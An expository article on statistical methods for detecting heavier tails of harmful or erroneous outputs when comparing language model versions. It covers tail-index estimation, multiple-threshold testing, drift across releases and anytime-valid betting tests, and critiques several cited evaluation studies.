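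Dominance is a strict standard, and a model with a heavier tail can easily fail to meet it. In the opening example, the new model produces bad outputs twice as often as the old one but has a slightly lower average score. Its worst 2% of outputs average 0.9, compared with 0.465 for the old model, so neither model dominates. For a release decision, it makes more sense to compare the CVaRs only over small fractions, such as all those up to the worst 5%.

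### Fitting a curve to the tail

CVaR cannot distinguish a tail whose exceedances are all farther out from one that falls more slowly. Both changes gave 30 in the example above. To separate them, statisticians fit a generalised Pareto distribution to the scores above a threshold u. Under broad conditions, if u is high enough, the probability that an exceedance lies more than y above u is about

(1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ).

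The scale σ measures how far the exceedances typically spread, and the shape ξ is the tail index. If ξ is zero, the formula becomes e^(−y/σ), an exponential tail. If ξ is negative, the tail ends at a maximum score. The average distance above the threshold is σ/(1 − ξ) if ξ is below 1.

The invented baseline has σ = 5 and ξ = 0.5, so exceedances lie an average distance of 10 above the threshold. Doubling each exceedance's distance changes σ to 10 and leaves ξ at 0.5. The tail that falls more slowly has σ = 6.7 and ξ = 0.67.

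Small differences in shape have large effects far above the threshold. If two tails have the same σ, but one has ξ = 0 and the other has ξ = 0.1, the second is 2.6 times as likely to produce an exceedance more than 5σ above the threshold and about 22 times as likely to produce one more than 10σ above it. An evaluator might therefore want to know ξ, but an error in estimating it can make a forecast of very rare outputs badly wrong.

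Unfortunately, ξ is hard to estimate. With N exceedances, the standard error of the usual maximum-likelihood estimate is about (1 + ξ)/√N. To compare two models with N exceedances each, the evaluator divides the difference between the estimates by (1 + ξ)√(2/N). For an 80% chance of detecting a difference of Δ in a two-sided test at the 5% level, Zhou derives the requirement

N ≥ 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (1 + ξ)² / Δ².

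When ξ is near zero, detecting a difference of 0.10 in ξ takes about 1,570 exceedances from each model, and detecting a difference of 0.05 takes about 6,280. Detecting a doubled exceedance rate takes about 19 exceedances from the baseline model. For the invented model with the slower fall, detecting the difference in ξ would take about 1,400 exceedances from each model, or 140,000 outputs from each at a 1% exceedance rate. With the 50 exceedances in the table above, the typical z for its tail index is about 0.5, less than half that of the rank test.

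The Hill estimator estimates ξ as the average of ln(score/u) over the exceedances. It is more precise because it assumes that the tail is already an exact power law at the threshold, but the estimate can be wrong if that assumption is false. For the model with doubled distances, ξ is still 0.5, but the Hill estimate at a threshold of 10 averages 0.77. This is higher than the 0.67 it gives for the model whose tail does fall more slowly.

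*Identification and Inference for Causal Effects in Extremes Under General Conditions* (Leimenstoll and Schienle, 2026) uses this estimator to test whether two tail indices are equal, as a preliminary step in studying whether one extreme event causes another. In simulations with 10,000 values from each of two Student's t-distributions, the test nearly always distinguished an index of 1/2 from 1/4, but distinguished 1/3 from 1/4 only about half the time. When the indices were equal, it gave false positives 4–5% of the time, as it should.

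The false-positive rate rose to about 13% when the variables also contained different amounts of a shared, lighter-tailed component. This component did not change the tail indices, but it changed the scores at the thresholds a real sample can reach. Old and new models will often differ in this way, so a significant result from such a test may reflect an ordinary difference in scores.

### Severity slopes above different cut-offs

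*ERRORQUAKE* (Wang, 2026) claims that models with the same error rate often have very different tails. The study asked 21 open-weight models 10,000 factual questions. Two judge models scored each answer for error severity, from 0 (correct) to 4 (major fabrication) in steps of 0.5, and a third helped settle large disagreements. These scores measure factual errors, not harm in general, but the statistical problem is the same.

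Borrowing from the study of earthquakes, Wang summarises each tail by a slope, b. If b is 1, errors at least one point more severe are ten times rarer, and a smaller b means that severe errors thin out more slowly. The estimate is

b = 0.434 / (average distance above the cut-off + 0.25),

where the cut-off is the lowest score included and 0.25 allows for the half-point steps.

Of the 210 pairs of models, 31 had error rates within five percentage points of each other and 95% intervals for b that didn't overlap. The paper's headline figure is 85 pairs, which it attributes to human scoring of 186,521 items, but the appendix it cites for that scoring doesn't describe it. The appendix instead describes a study in which three people rated 519 answers from 15 models. Their ratings agreed well with each other and gave much the same ranking of the models by b as the judges' ratings did (a correlation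 of 0.89).

Wang checked the 31 pairs by leaving out one subject at a time, which gave between 25 and 41 pairs, and by combining the two judges' scores in other ways, which gave between 7 and 58. The ranking of models changed greatly when the scale had fewer levels. Its correlation with the original ranking was 0.43 with seven levels and 0.16 with five, below the study's target of 0.85.

A more serious problem is that the software set a separate cut-off for each model, at the value where the curve fitted best. The cut-off was 2 or higher for most models but 0.5 for DeepSeek-V3.2, so that model's slope describes all its errors, including trivial ones. According to the published intervals and cut-offs, the two slopes have different cut-offs in 28 of the 31 pairs.

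The paper's main example compares DeepSeek-V3.2 with Ministral-14B, a smaller model from Mistral. Both made errors in about 59% of their answers to a batch of about 4,000 questions, but DeepSeek's slope was 0.655 and Ministral's was 1.122, so DeepSeek appears to have a much heavier tail. The table shows the slopes above shared cut-offs, recalculated from the published error rates.

| Severity at or above | DeepSeek-V3.2, share of answers | Ministral-14B, share of answers | DeepSeek-V3.2, slope b | Ministral-14B, slope b |
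|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 15.0% | 20.8% | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| 2.0 | 6.9% | 10.0% | 1.19 | 1.18 |
| 2.5 | 1.10% | 1.83% | 0.93 | 1.12 |
| 3.0 | 0.43% | 0.43% | 1.41 | 1.28 |

The slopes are almost the same above 1.5 and 2.0. Above 2.5 they differ by about one standard error, since they are estimated from only 44 errors for DeepSeek-V3.2 and 73 for Ministral. DeepSeek-V3.2, which supposedly has the heavier tail, also makes fewer severe errors at the first three levels and about as many at the fourth. Treating the answers as independent, a one-sided test of whether Ministral has the higher rate of severe errors above 2.5 gives a p-value of about 0.5%.

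The comparison between DeepSeek-V3.1 and V3.2 is more relevant to a developer. Their error rates are nearly equal, and when Wang fitted both versions above the same cut-off, their slopes differed by 0.006, with a p-value of 0.87. With different cut-offs (V3.1's was 2.5), the intervals for their slopes were far apart, at 0.83 to 1.06 for V3.1 and 0.58 to 0.61 for V3.2.

The broader claim that models differ in the severity of their errors survives this criticism. The study still distinguishes 22 pairs of models with a shared cut-off of 1.5, 38 with 2.0 and 27 with 2.5, but only 2 with 3.0. Simple counts of severe errors distinguish more pairs. Among pairs with similar error rates, Fisher's exact test, corrected for testing many pairs, found significant differences in the rate of errors scoring at least 2.5 for 76 pairs and at least 3.0 for 58.

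### Three false differences in tail shape

Zhou asked whether the tail index reveals anything about a model that its average and CVaR do not. Four small open models each continued 30,000 text snippets, and Detoxify, an automatic toxicity classifier, scored the continuations from 0 to 1. Before the main runs, Zhou fixed five conditions that a pair of models had to meet:

1. The 95% interval for the difference in average score lies within a narrow band around zero.
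2. The same is true of the difference in CVaR for the worst 10% of outputs, with a band twice as wide.
3. Each model has at least 500 exceedances.
4. A goodness-of-fit test does not reject the generalised Pareto curve for either model.
5. Each estimate of ξ changes by less than 0.05 when the threshold moves up or down by two percentiles.

A pair that met all five criteria would count as different in shape if the 95% intervals for ξ did not overlap and the estimates differed by more than 0.10. No pair passed, but three intermediate results could have been mistaken for discoveries.

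A pilot with 2,000 prompts compared Qwen2.5-3B with a copy of itself whose inputs contained random noise. The estimates of ξ were 0.69 and 0.97, a difference of 0.28. Each estimate used only 100 exceedances, though the curve passed the goodness-of-fit test both times. With 30,000 prompts, the difference shrank to 0.009. The standard-error formula could have been used to spot the problem in the pilot, since the difference of 0.28 was only slightly more than one standard error.

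On the original 0-to-1 scale, the tails appeared very heavy, with the four models' estimated tail indices ranging from 0.91 to 1.21. An index of 1 or more implies an infinite average, which is impossible for a score that cannot exceed 1. Near that ceiling, the classifier gave almost the same score to a violent threat, a sports fan's rant and a quoted argument. At a higher threshold, the estimate for Mistral-Nemo fell from 1.21 to −1.01 because so many scores were just below 1.

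Zhou then converted each score s to ln(s/(1 − s)), which has no upper limit. Above the 99th percentile, the curve now fitted all four models, with tail index estimates between −0.18 and 0. Converting the scores changes the tail index, although it doesn't change counts or ranks, so the index describes the outputs only on the chosen scale. The paper therefore goes too far in calling these light tails the true ones.

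The third false difference appeared when Zhou tried five thresholds on the converted scores. At the 97th percentile alone, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.1-8B seemed to differ by 0.139, with intervals that did not overlap. The fifth condition ruled this out because Qwen's estimate was unstable. The paper reports that the estimate moved by more than 0.05 in both directions, but its published values at the 97th and 99th percentiles, 0.008 and −0.004, are close, so the instability must be below the 97th percentile.

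The final comparison does not fully meet the protocol's conditions. Zhou chose the 99th percentile after seeing which threshold gave a good fit for all four models. At that threshold, each model has only 300 exceedances, below the required 500, and the stability check is impossible because no threshold is two percentiles higher. Only one pair, again Qwen and Llama-3.1-8B, was similar enough in average and CVaR to qualify. Their estimates differed by 0.095, with a standard error of about 0.08, so the true difference could be zero or as large as 0.2.

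Zhou acknowledges most of this, and says that the test detected no sufficiently large difference in the one suitable pair, not that it proved none exists. In simulations with 1,500 exceedances per model, the full pass rule detected a true difference of 0.15 about 90% of the time, but a difference of 0.10 less than half the time. The protocol has never accepted a real difference between language models.

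An earlier test scored the same outputs a second way, by how unlikely the text was under another model, and the generalised Pareto curve did not fit any of the tails. The highest-scoring outputs were a mixture of computer code, website boilerplate and leftover formatting. Harmful outputs may be just as varied, and there is no obvious reason for a tail that mixes insults with weapons advice to follow a single smooth curve.

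### Whether the studies conflict

The two studies measured different things, which may explain why they appear to disagree about whether models differ in their tails. The slope in *ERRORQUAKE* depends only on the average distance above a cut-off. Using it amounts to assuming that ξ is zero in the generalised Pareto curve and estimating the scale σ. Two models with different slopes could therefore have the same tail index. As Wang acknowledges, the scores also cannot have a heavy tail in the strict sense, because the severity scale stops at 4.

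The two studies also chose pairs of models differently. Wang matched models on how often they made errors and let severity vary, while Zhou required similar averages and similar CVaRs before comparing tail indices. A pair with equal error rates but more severe errors from one model would count as a discovery in Wang's study but be excluded from Zhou's. Zhou's toxicity study excluded three of its six pairs because Mistral-Nemo's average and CVaR were more than twice those of the other models. It therefore also found large differences in the severity of the tails, but not in their shape.

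There is good evidence that models differ in how often they produce severe outputs, but very little that they differ in tail index. For scores with a ceiling, which include most harm scores, an evaluator can omit the tail index with little loss and report exceedance counts and a severity test above the same threshold. The index is worth estimating only when the score is open-ended, such as an estimate of damage done, and there are well over a thousand exceedances from each model.

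## Testing at several thresholds and across successive model versions

An evaluator who runs 20 independent comparisons at the 5% level has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm, even if none of the models differ. *Multiple Testing* (Hemerik, 2026) gives the general formula for k independent tests at level α as 1 − (1 − α)^k. The number of comparisons grows quickly when an evaluator tries several thresholds, tests every new version, or checks the results while outputs are still coming in.

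### Several thresholds in one comparison

Counts at different thresholds overlap, because every output above 0.9 is also above 0.8. False alarms are therefore less frequent than with independent tests, but still too frequent. If an evaluator tests three thresholds at the 5% level, and each threshold has half as many exceedances as the one below it, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 11%, compared with 14% for three independent tests. Goldman and Kaplan (2017), in *Comparing distributions by multiple testing across quantiles or CDF values*, report that this chance can be as high as 30% with many points of comparison.

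The following example has 5,000 independent outputs from each model and four thresholds.

| Threshold | Exceedances, both models | From the new model | z | One-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 100 | 58 | 1.6 | 7% |
| 0.7 | 50 | 33 | 2.3 | 1.6% |
| 0.8 | 25 | 17 | 1.8 | 5.4% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 7 | 1.3 | 17% |

An evaluator who chooses one threshold in advance needs no correction for multiple tests. But only 0.7 would have given a significant result here, so an evaluator who chose any other threshold would have missed the difference. The Bonferroni correction lets the evaluator run all four tests and gives a p-value of 6.6%. It is valid however the tests depend on one another because it allows for the worst case. Tests at overlapping thresholds are far from that case, so the correction is stricter than necessary here.

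A third method works like the combined test for Stephenson scores and compares the largest standardised difference with what shuffled labels produce:

1. Choose the thresholds before comparing the models.
2. At each threshold, subtract the new model's expected number of exceedances from its actual number and divide by the standard deviation. Keep the largest of these z-scores.
3. Shuffle the model labels within prompts, recalculate the z-scores at all the thresholds from that one shuffle, and record the largest.
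4. Repeat step 3 many times and calculate the p-value from the shuffles as before.

In the example, the p-value is about 3.5%, so this method detects a difference that Bonferroni misses. If the models do not differ, the chance of a z of at least 2.26 (the unrounded value at 0.7) is 1.0% at the lowest threshold, then 1.6%, 0.7% and 1.1%. These add up to about 4.5%, less than Bonferroni's 6.6%, because counts are whole numbers and z can't equal exactly 2.26 at the other thresholds. The p-value is lower still because some shuffles reach 2.26 at two or more thresholds, and the method counts each shuffle only once.

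The largest-difference method's advantage over Bonferroni grows with the number of thresholds. With 20 thresholds whose exceedance counts rise by a constant ratio from 50 to 500, Bonferroni requires a z of 2.8 at one of them, while the largest-difference method requires about 2.4. *Asymptotic optimality of the Westfall–Young permutation procedure for multiple testing under dependence* (2011) reports power gains of 20% to 250% over a refined Bonferroni method, but the largest gains came with many highly correlated tests. An evaluator with three or four thresholds should expect a much smaller gain.

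The method can also identify the thresholds at which the models differ. A threshold is significant if its z is above the 95th percentile of the shuffled maxima. Hemerik shows that this keeps the chance of any false claim at 5%, provided shuffling doesn't change the joint distribution of the counts at thresholds where the models are equal. Independent outputs satisfy this condition, because two models with equal exceedance rates at several thresholds also have equal shares of outputs between those thresholds. If both models answered the same prompts, the guarantee for individual thresholds is only approximate.

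Goldman and Kaplan show that the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test can also identify where two distributions differ without raising the overall false-positive rate, but the test is weak in the tails. In their example, the null hypothesis puts every value between 0 and 1, yet the test doesn't reject it at the 10% level even when 500 of 200,000 observations exceed one million. Their alternative is equally sensitive across the whole distribution. For harm scores, this still allocates most of the permitted false-positive rate to harmless outputs, so testing at a few high thresholds is better.

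Correcting for multiple tests only works if the evaluator counts every threshold tried. *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* found a false difference in tail index at one of five thresholds, which would have looked convincing if the paper had not reported the other four.

### Small rises that accumulate

Developers usually compare a new version with the one it replaces. If each of ten successive versions exceeds the threshold 1.2 times as often as the one before it, the tenth exceeds it 1.2¹⁰ ≈ 6.2 times as often as the original. The table shows a hypothetical case with 5,000 outputs from each version, where 50 of the original's outputs exceed the threshold.

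| Version | Exceedance rate relative to the original | Typical z against the previous version | Typical z against the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1.20 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 2nd | 1.44 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| 3rd | 1.73 | 1.1 | 3.1 |
| 4th | 2.07 | 1.3 | 4.3 |
| 10th | 6.19 | 2.2 | 13.7 |

A significant result requires a z of about 1.6. The comparison with the original will probably detect the drift by the second or third version. Comparisons with the previous version will probably also produce some significant results over the ten releases, but each will show a rise of only about 20%, which is easy to accept. A non-inferiority test with a tolerable ratio of 2 doesn't protect against the drift, since each version has at least an 80% chance of passing against its predecessor.

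Medical researchers call this problem bio-creep. *Is there a danger of "biocreep" with non-inferiority trials?* (Beryl and Vach, 2011) describes it as a slightly inferior treatment becoming the standard of comparison in the next trial. *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials* illustrates it with four successive treatments that are 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% less effective than the original. For migraine drugs, *A victim of its own progress* recommends basing the tolerable loss partly on the first drug's trials against placebo.

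The equivalent for language models is a fixed reference model, such as the last version that passed a full safety review. Comparing each release with both the reference and its own predecessor shows the total change since the reference and the effect of the latest update. The reference sample should be large, because sampling error in it affects every later comparison. If it happens to contain 40 exceedances instead of the expected 50, every later version's exceedance rate relative to the reference will look 25% higher than it is.

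The judge model also has to stay the same across tests. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) used GPT-4o to judge the behaviour of AI agents and measured how strongly the judge influenced them. The measure averaged 1.18 in eight runs in May 2026. In eight identical runs in June, with the same dated model name, it was exactly zero every time. The paper calls an unannounced update the only plausible explanation, though eight exact zeros could also indicate a software fault. Either way, evaluators should keep the text of the reference outputs, not just the scores, and have the current judge rescore them alongside the new outputs.

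A reference model that runs on a provider's servers can also change. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) distinguishes changing how a provider runs a model from replacing it with another model. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) points out that nothing in an old audit result shows that it has expired. An evaluator can avoid this problem for the reference model by storing its outputs, but still has to retest the current model.

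Drift can also be limited to one kind of behaviour or one setting. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment with deliberately induced drift that a single overall score would have missed. It recommends testing models with reasoning both on and off, because a change can show up in only one of these settings.

Testing every release at the 5% level will eventually produce a false alarm. An evaluator could limit the total risk to 5% by allowing 2.5% for the first release, 1.25% for the second, and so on, but the tenth release's result would have to be significant at the 0.005% level. It is more practical to test each release at 5% and repeat any significant comparison with fresh outputs from both models. A new model that is no different from the old one would have at most a 1 in 400 chance of failing both tests.

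### Stopping as soon as the evidence is strong

Repeatedly testing one comparison as outputs accumulate also raises the false-positive rate. If an evaluator runs a 5% count test after 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000 outputs from each model and stops at the first significant result, the false-positive rate is about 11%. An evaluator who kept testing after every output would be certain to get a significant result eventually. An anytime-valid test keeps its stated false-positive rate however often the evaluator checks the results.

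One way to build such a test is to bet against the null hypothesis. Both models answer each prompt once, and the evaluator uses only the prompts on which exactly one model exceeds the threshold. The evaluator starts with an evidence score of 1, multiplies it by 4/3 each time the new model is the one that exceeds the threshold and by 2/3 each time the baseline is, and reports a heavier tail if the score reaches 20.

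These factors come from a guess that the new model will produce two-thirds of the exceedances on such prompts. Under the null hypothesis it produces half, so the factor is (2/3)/(1/2) = 4/3 when the new model produces the exceedance and (1/3)/(1/2) = 2/3 when the old model does. If the models do not differ, the two factors are equally likely and average 1, so the bet is fair. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) describes the evidence in tests like this, called an e-value, as a bettor's winnings in a game that is fair when the null hypothesis is true.

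The limit of 20 keeps the false alarm rate at or below 5% because the bets are fair. Suppose the evaluator stops when the evidence reaches 20, or at some maximum number of prompts. Over many repetitions with identical models, the average final evidence is 1. If a fraction q of the repetitions reach 20, they contribute at least 20q to that average, so q can't be more than 1/20, or 5%. This holds for any maximum, so it also holds for an evaluation with no planned end. If each exceedance is less likely to come from the new model than from the baseline, the bets lose on average, and false alarms are even rarer.

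With 30 new exceedances and 10 baseline ones, the evidence is

(4/3)³⁰ × (2/3)¹⁰ ≈ 97.

If the exceedances had arrived in a repeating pattern of three from the new model and one from the baseline, the evidence would have passed 20 at the 23rd exceedance, and the evaluator could have stopped there. However, allowing for early stopping makes the p-value larger. Dividing 1 by the evidence gives a valid p-value, here 1.0%, while an ordinary count test planned for exactly 40 such prompts would give 0.11%.

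If the new model really produces two-thirds of these exceedances, the test needs about 55 of them on average. That is similar to the 60 that the ordinary test needs for 80% power, but any one run may take much longer. With a guess of two-thirds, the evidence shrinks on average if the new model's exceedances outnumber the baseline's by less than about 1.41 to 1, and the test may never detect the difference. An evaluator can reduce this risk by splitting the initial stake among several guesses, such as ratios of 1.2, 1.5, 2 and 4, and adding up the results, since the total is still fair.

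*Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) extends betting tests to audits that use the results so far to choose what to sample next. Choosing samples this way is safe for comparing two models when the null hypothesis is that they behave the same on every prompt. If the null hypothesis is only that their overall rates are equal, an auditor could wrongly reject it by concentrating on subjects where the new model happens to be worse.

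### A bet that a neural network learns

*Nonparametric Two-Sample Testing by Betting* (2021) gives a general way to build sequential two-sample tests without assuming a form for the distributions. Richter, He and colleagues (2024), in *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, apply a later version in which a neural network learns what to bet on. For each prompt, the evidence is multiplied by

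(1 + φ(b) − φ(b′)) / e^ε,

where b and b′ are the baseline's and new model's scores, and φ is a small network trained only on earlier prompts. Setting φ to −1/3 above a threshold and 0 below it, with ε = 0, gives exactly the bet with factors of 4/3 and 2/3.

The tolerance, ε, is the largest change that the evaluator is willing to ignore. Richter and colleagues measure the distance between two models as the largest difference in the average value of φ that any permitted network could produce. If the distance is at most ε, the factor averages no more than (1 + ε)/e^ε, which is never above 1, so the 5% bound still holds.

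Researchers tested small Llama 3, Gemma and Mistral models on prompts that tend to produce toxic text, and scored the outputs with Perspective API. They removed each model's safety training in stages by training it on unsafe answers, and saved ten versions along the way. With the tolerance set to zero and up to 2,000 outputs, the test detected even the versions closest to the original almost 80% of the time. When they compared each original model with itself, the false alarm rate stayed below 5%.

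They also trained Llama 3 on five sets of unrelated tasks, which raised its average toxicity. With the tolerance set to 0.0038, the distance produced by changing the sampling settings, the test detected all five versions every time. It detected them less often as the tolerance approached each version's true distance. At two tolerance settings, 3 of 24 runs wrongly reported a change beyond the tolerance. The paper gives the probability of this as at most 8.6%, but that is the limit for exactly three false alarms. The limit for three or more is 11.6%, which is still too high to suggest that the guarantee failed.

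The distance covers the whole distribution of scores, so a detection doesn't necessarily mean that the harmful tail is heavier. The test can also detect a change among harmless outputs, or that the new model is safer. Toxicity rose on average in these experiments, so they don't show how well the test detects a change confined to the tail.

The tolerance makes tail shifts especially hard to detect. Suppose the exceedance rate doubles from 1% to 2% and nothing else changes. The best possible bet gains about 0.17% per prompt, but a tolerance of 0.0038 subtracts 0.38% per prompt. The evidence would shrink, and the test would almost never detect the doubling, even though the distance between the models can be as high as 0.01. Richter and colleagues argue that a winning bet exists whenever the distance exceeds the tolerance, but this is guaranteed only when the tolerance is zero. With zero tolerance,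 the best bet would detect the doubling after about 1,850 prompts on average, and a network that has to learn the bet would need more.

An evaluator interested only in harm could require φ to be zero below a high threshold and never to increase as the score rises above that threshold. The bet would then gain only from worse outputs, and the 5% bound would still apply.

Richter and colleagues also repeated an ordinary Kolmogorov–Smirnov test after every batch of 25 outputs, up to 4,000. It gave false alarms in 8.3% of runs for Llama 3 and Gemma and none for Mistral, while their own test gave them in 4.2% of runs for Llama 3 and none for the other two. They conclude that repetition inflated the error rate. In theory it does, but 8.3% is only 2 of 24 runs, and a test with a true false-alarm rate of 5% would give at least 2 false alarms in 24 runs 34% of the time. Over all three models, the rate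 was 4 in 72, or 5.6%, which is surprisingly low for a test repeated up to 160 times per run. A likely reason is that both sets of outputs answered the same prompts, so they were more alike than the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test assumes.

### Monitoring a model already in use

After release, an evaluator may have only a stream of the current model's outputs, with no baseline answers to the same prompts. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) adapts betting to this case. The method stores a calibration set from before any change, and the bettor proposes a feature that may have become more common. The bet wins or loses on each new output depending on how that output compares with the calibration average. Because the change could begin at any time, a new bet starts with every output, and the method raises an alarm when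 the combined value of all the bets reaches a limit.

In the ideal case, a limit of 20 guarantees only that false alarms come at least 20 outputs apart on average, not that the false-positive rate is 5%. To average 10,000 outputs between false alarms, the evaluator needs a limit of 10,000, which also delays the detection of real changes. On three real data sets, including one from an AI system that writes clinical notes, monitors that learned what to look for detected changes faster than fixed ones.

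Zhou and colleagues found that calibration sets of only 30 items controlled false alarms well, but 30 would be far too few for rare harms. If 1% of outputs exceed the threshold, there is a 74% chance that 30 calibration outputs contain no exceedances. The estimated normal rate is then zero, so every later exceedance wins the bet and no output loses it, which causes false alarms too soon. The calibration set has to be large enough to contain many exceedances.

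Some cheaper methods test for any change in a model's outputs, without scoring harm. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) repeatedly sends a fixed set of prompts and accumulates evidence of a change with e-values. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) uses prompts for which two next words are almost equally likely, so that even a slight change in the model changes which word it outputs. It reports accuracy comparable to methods that use the model's word probabilities, at a thirtieth of the cost of the next-cheapest method that uses only the text. An evaluator could run such a check every day and repeat the full harm comparison whenever it detects a change.
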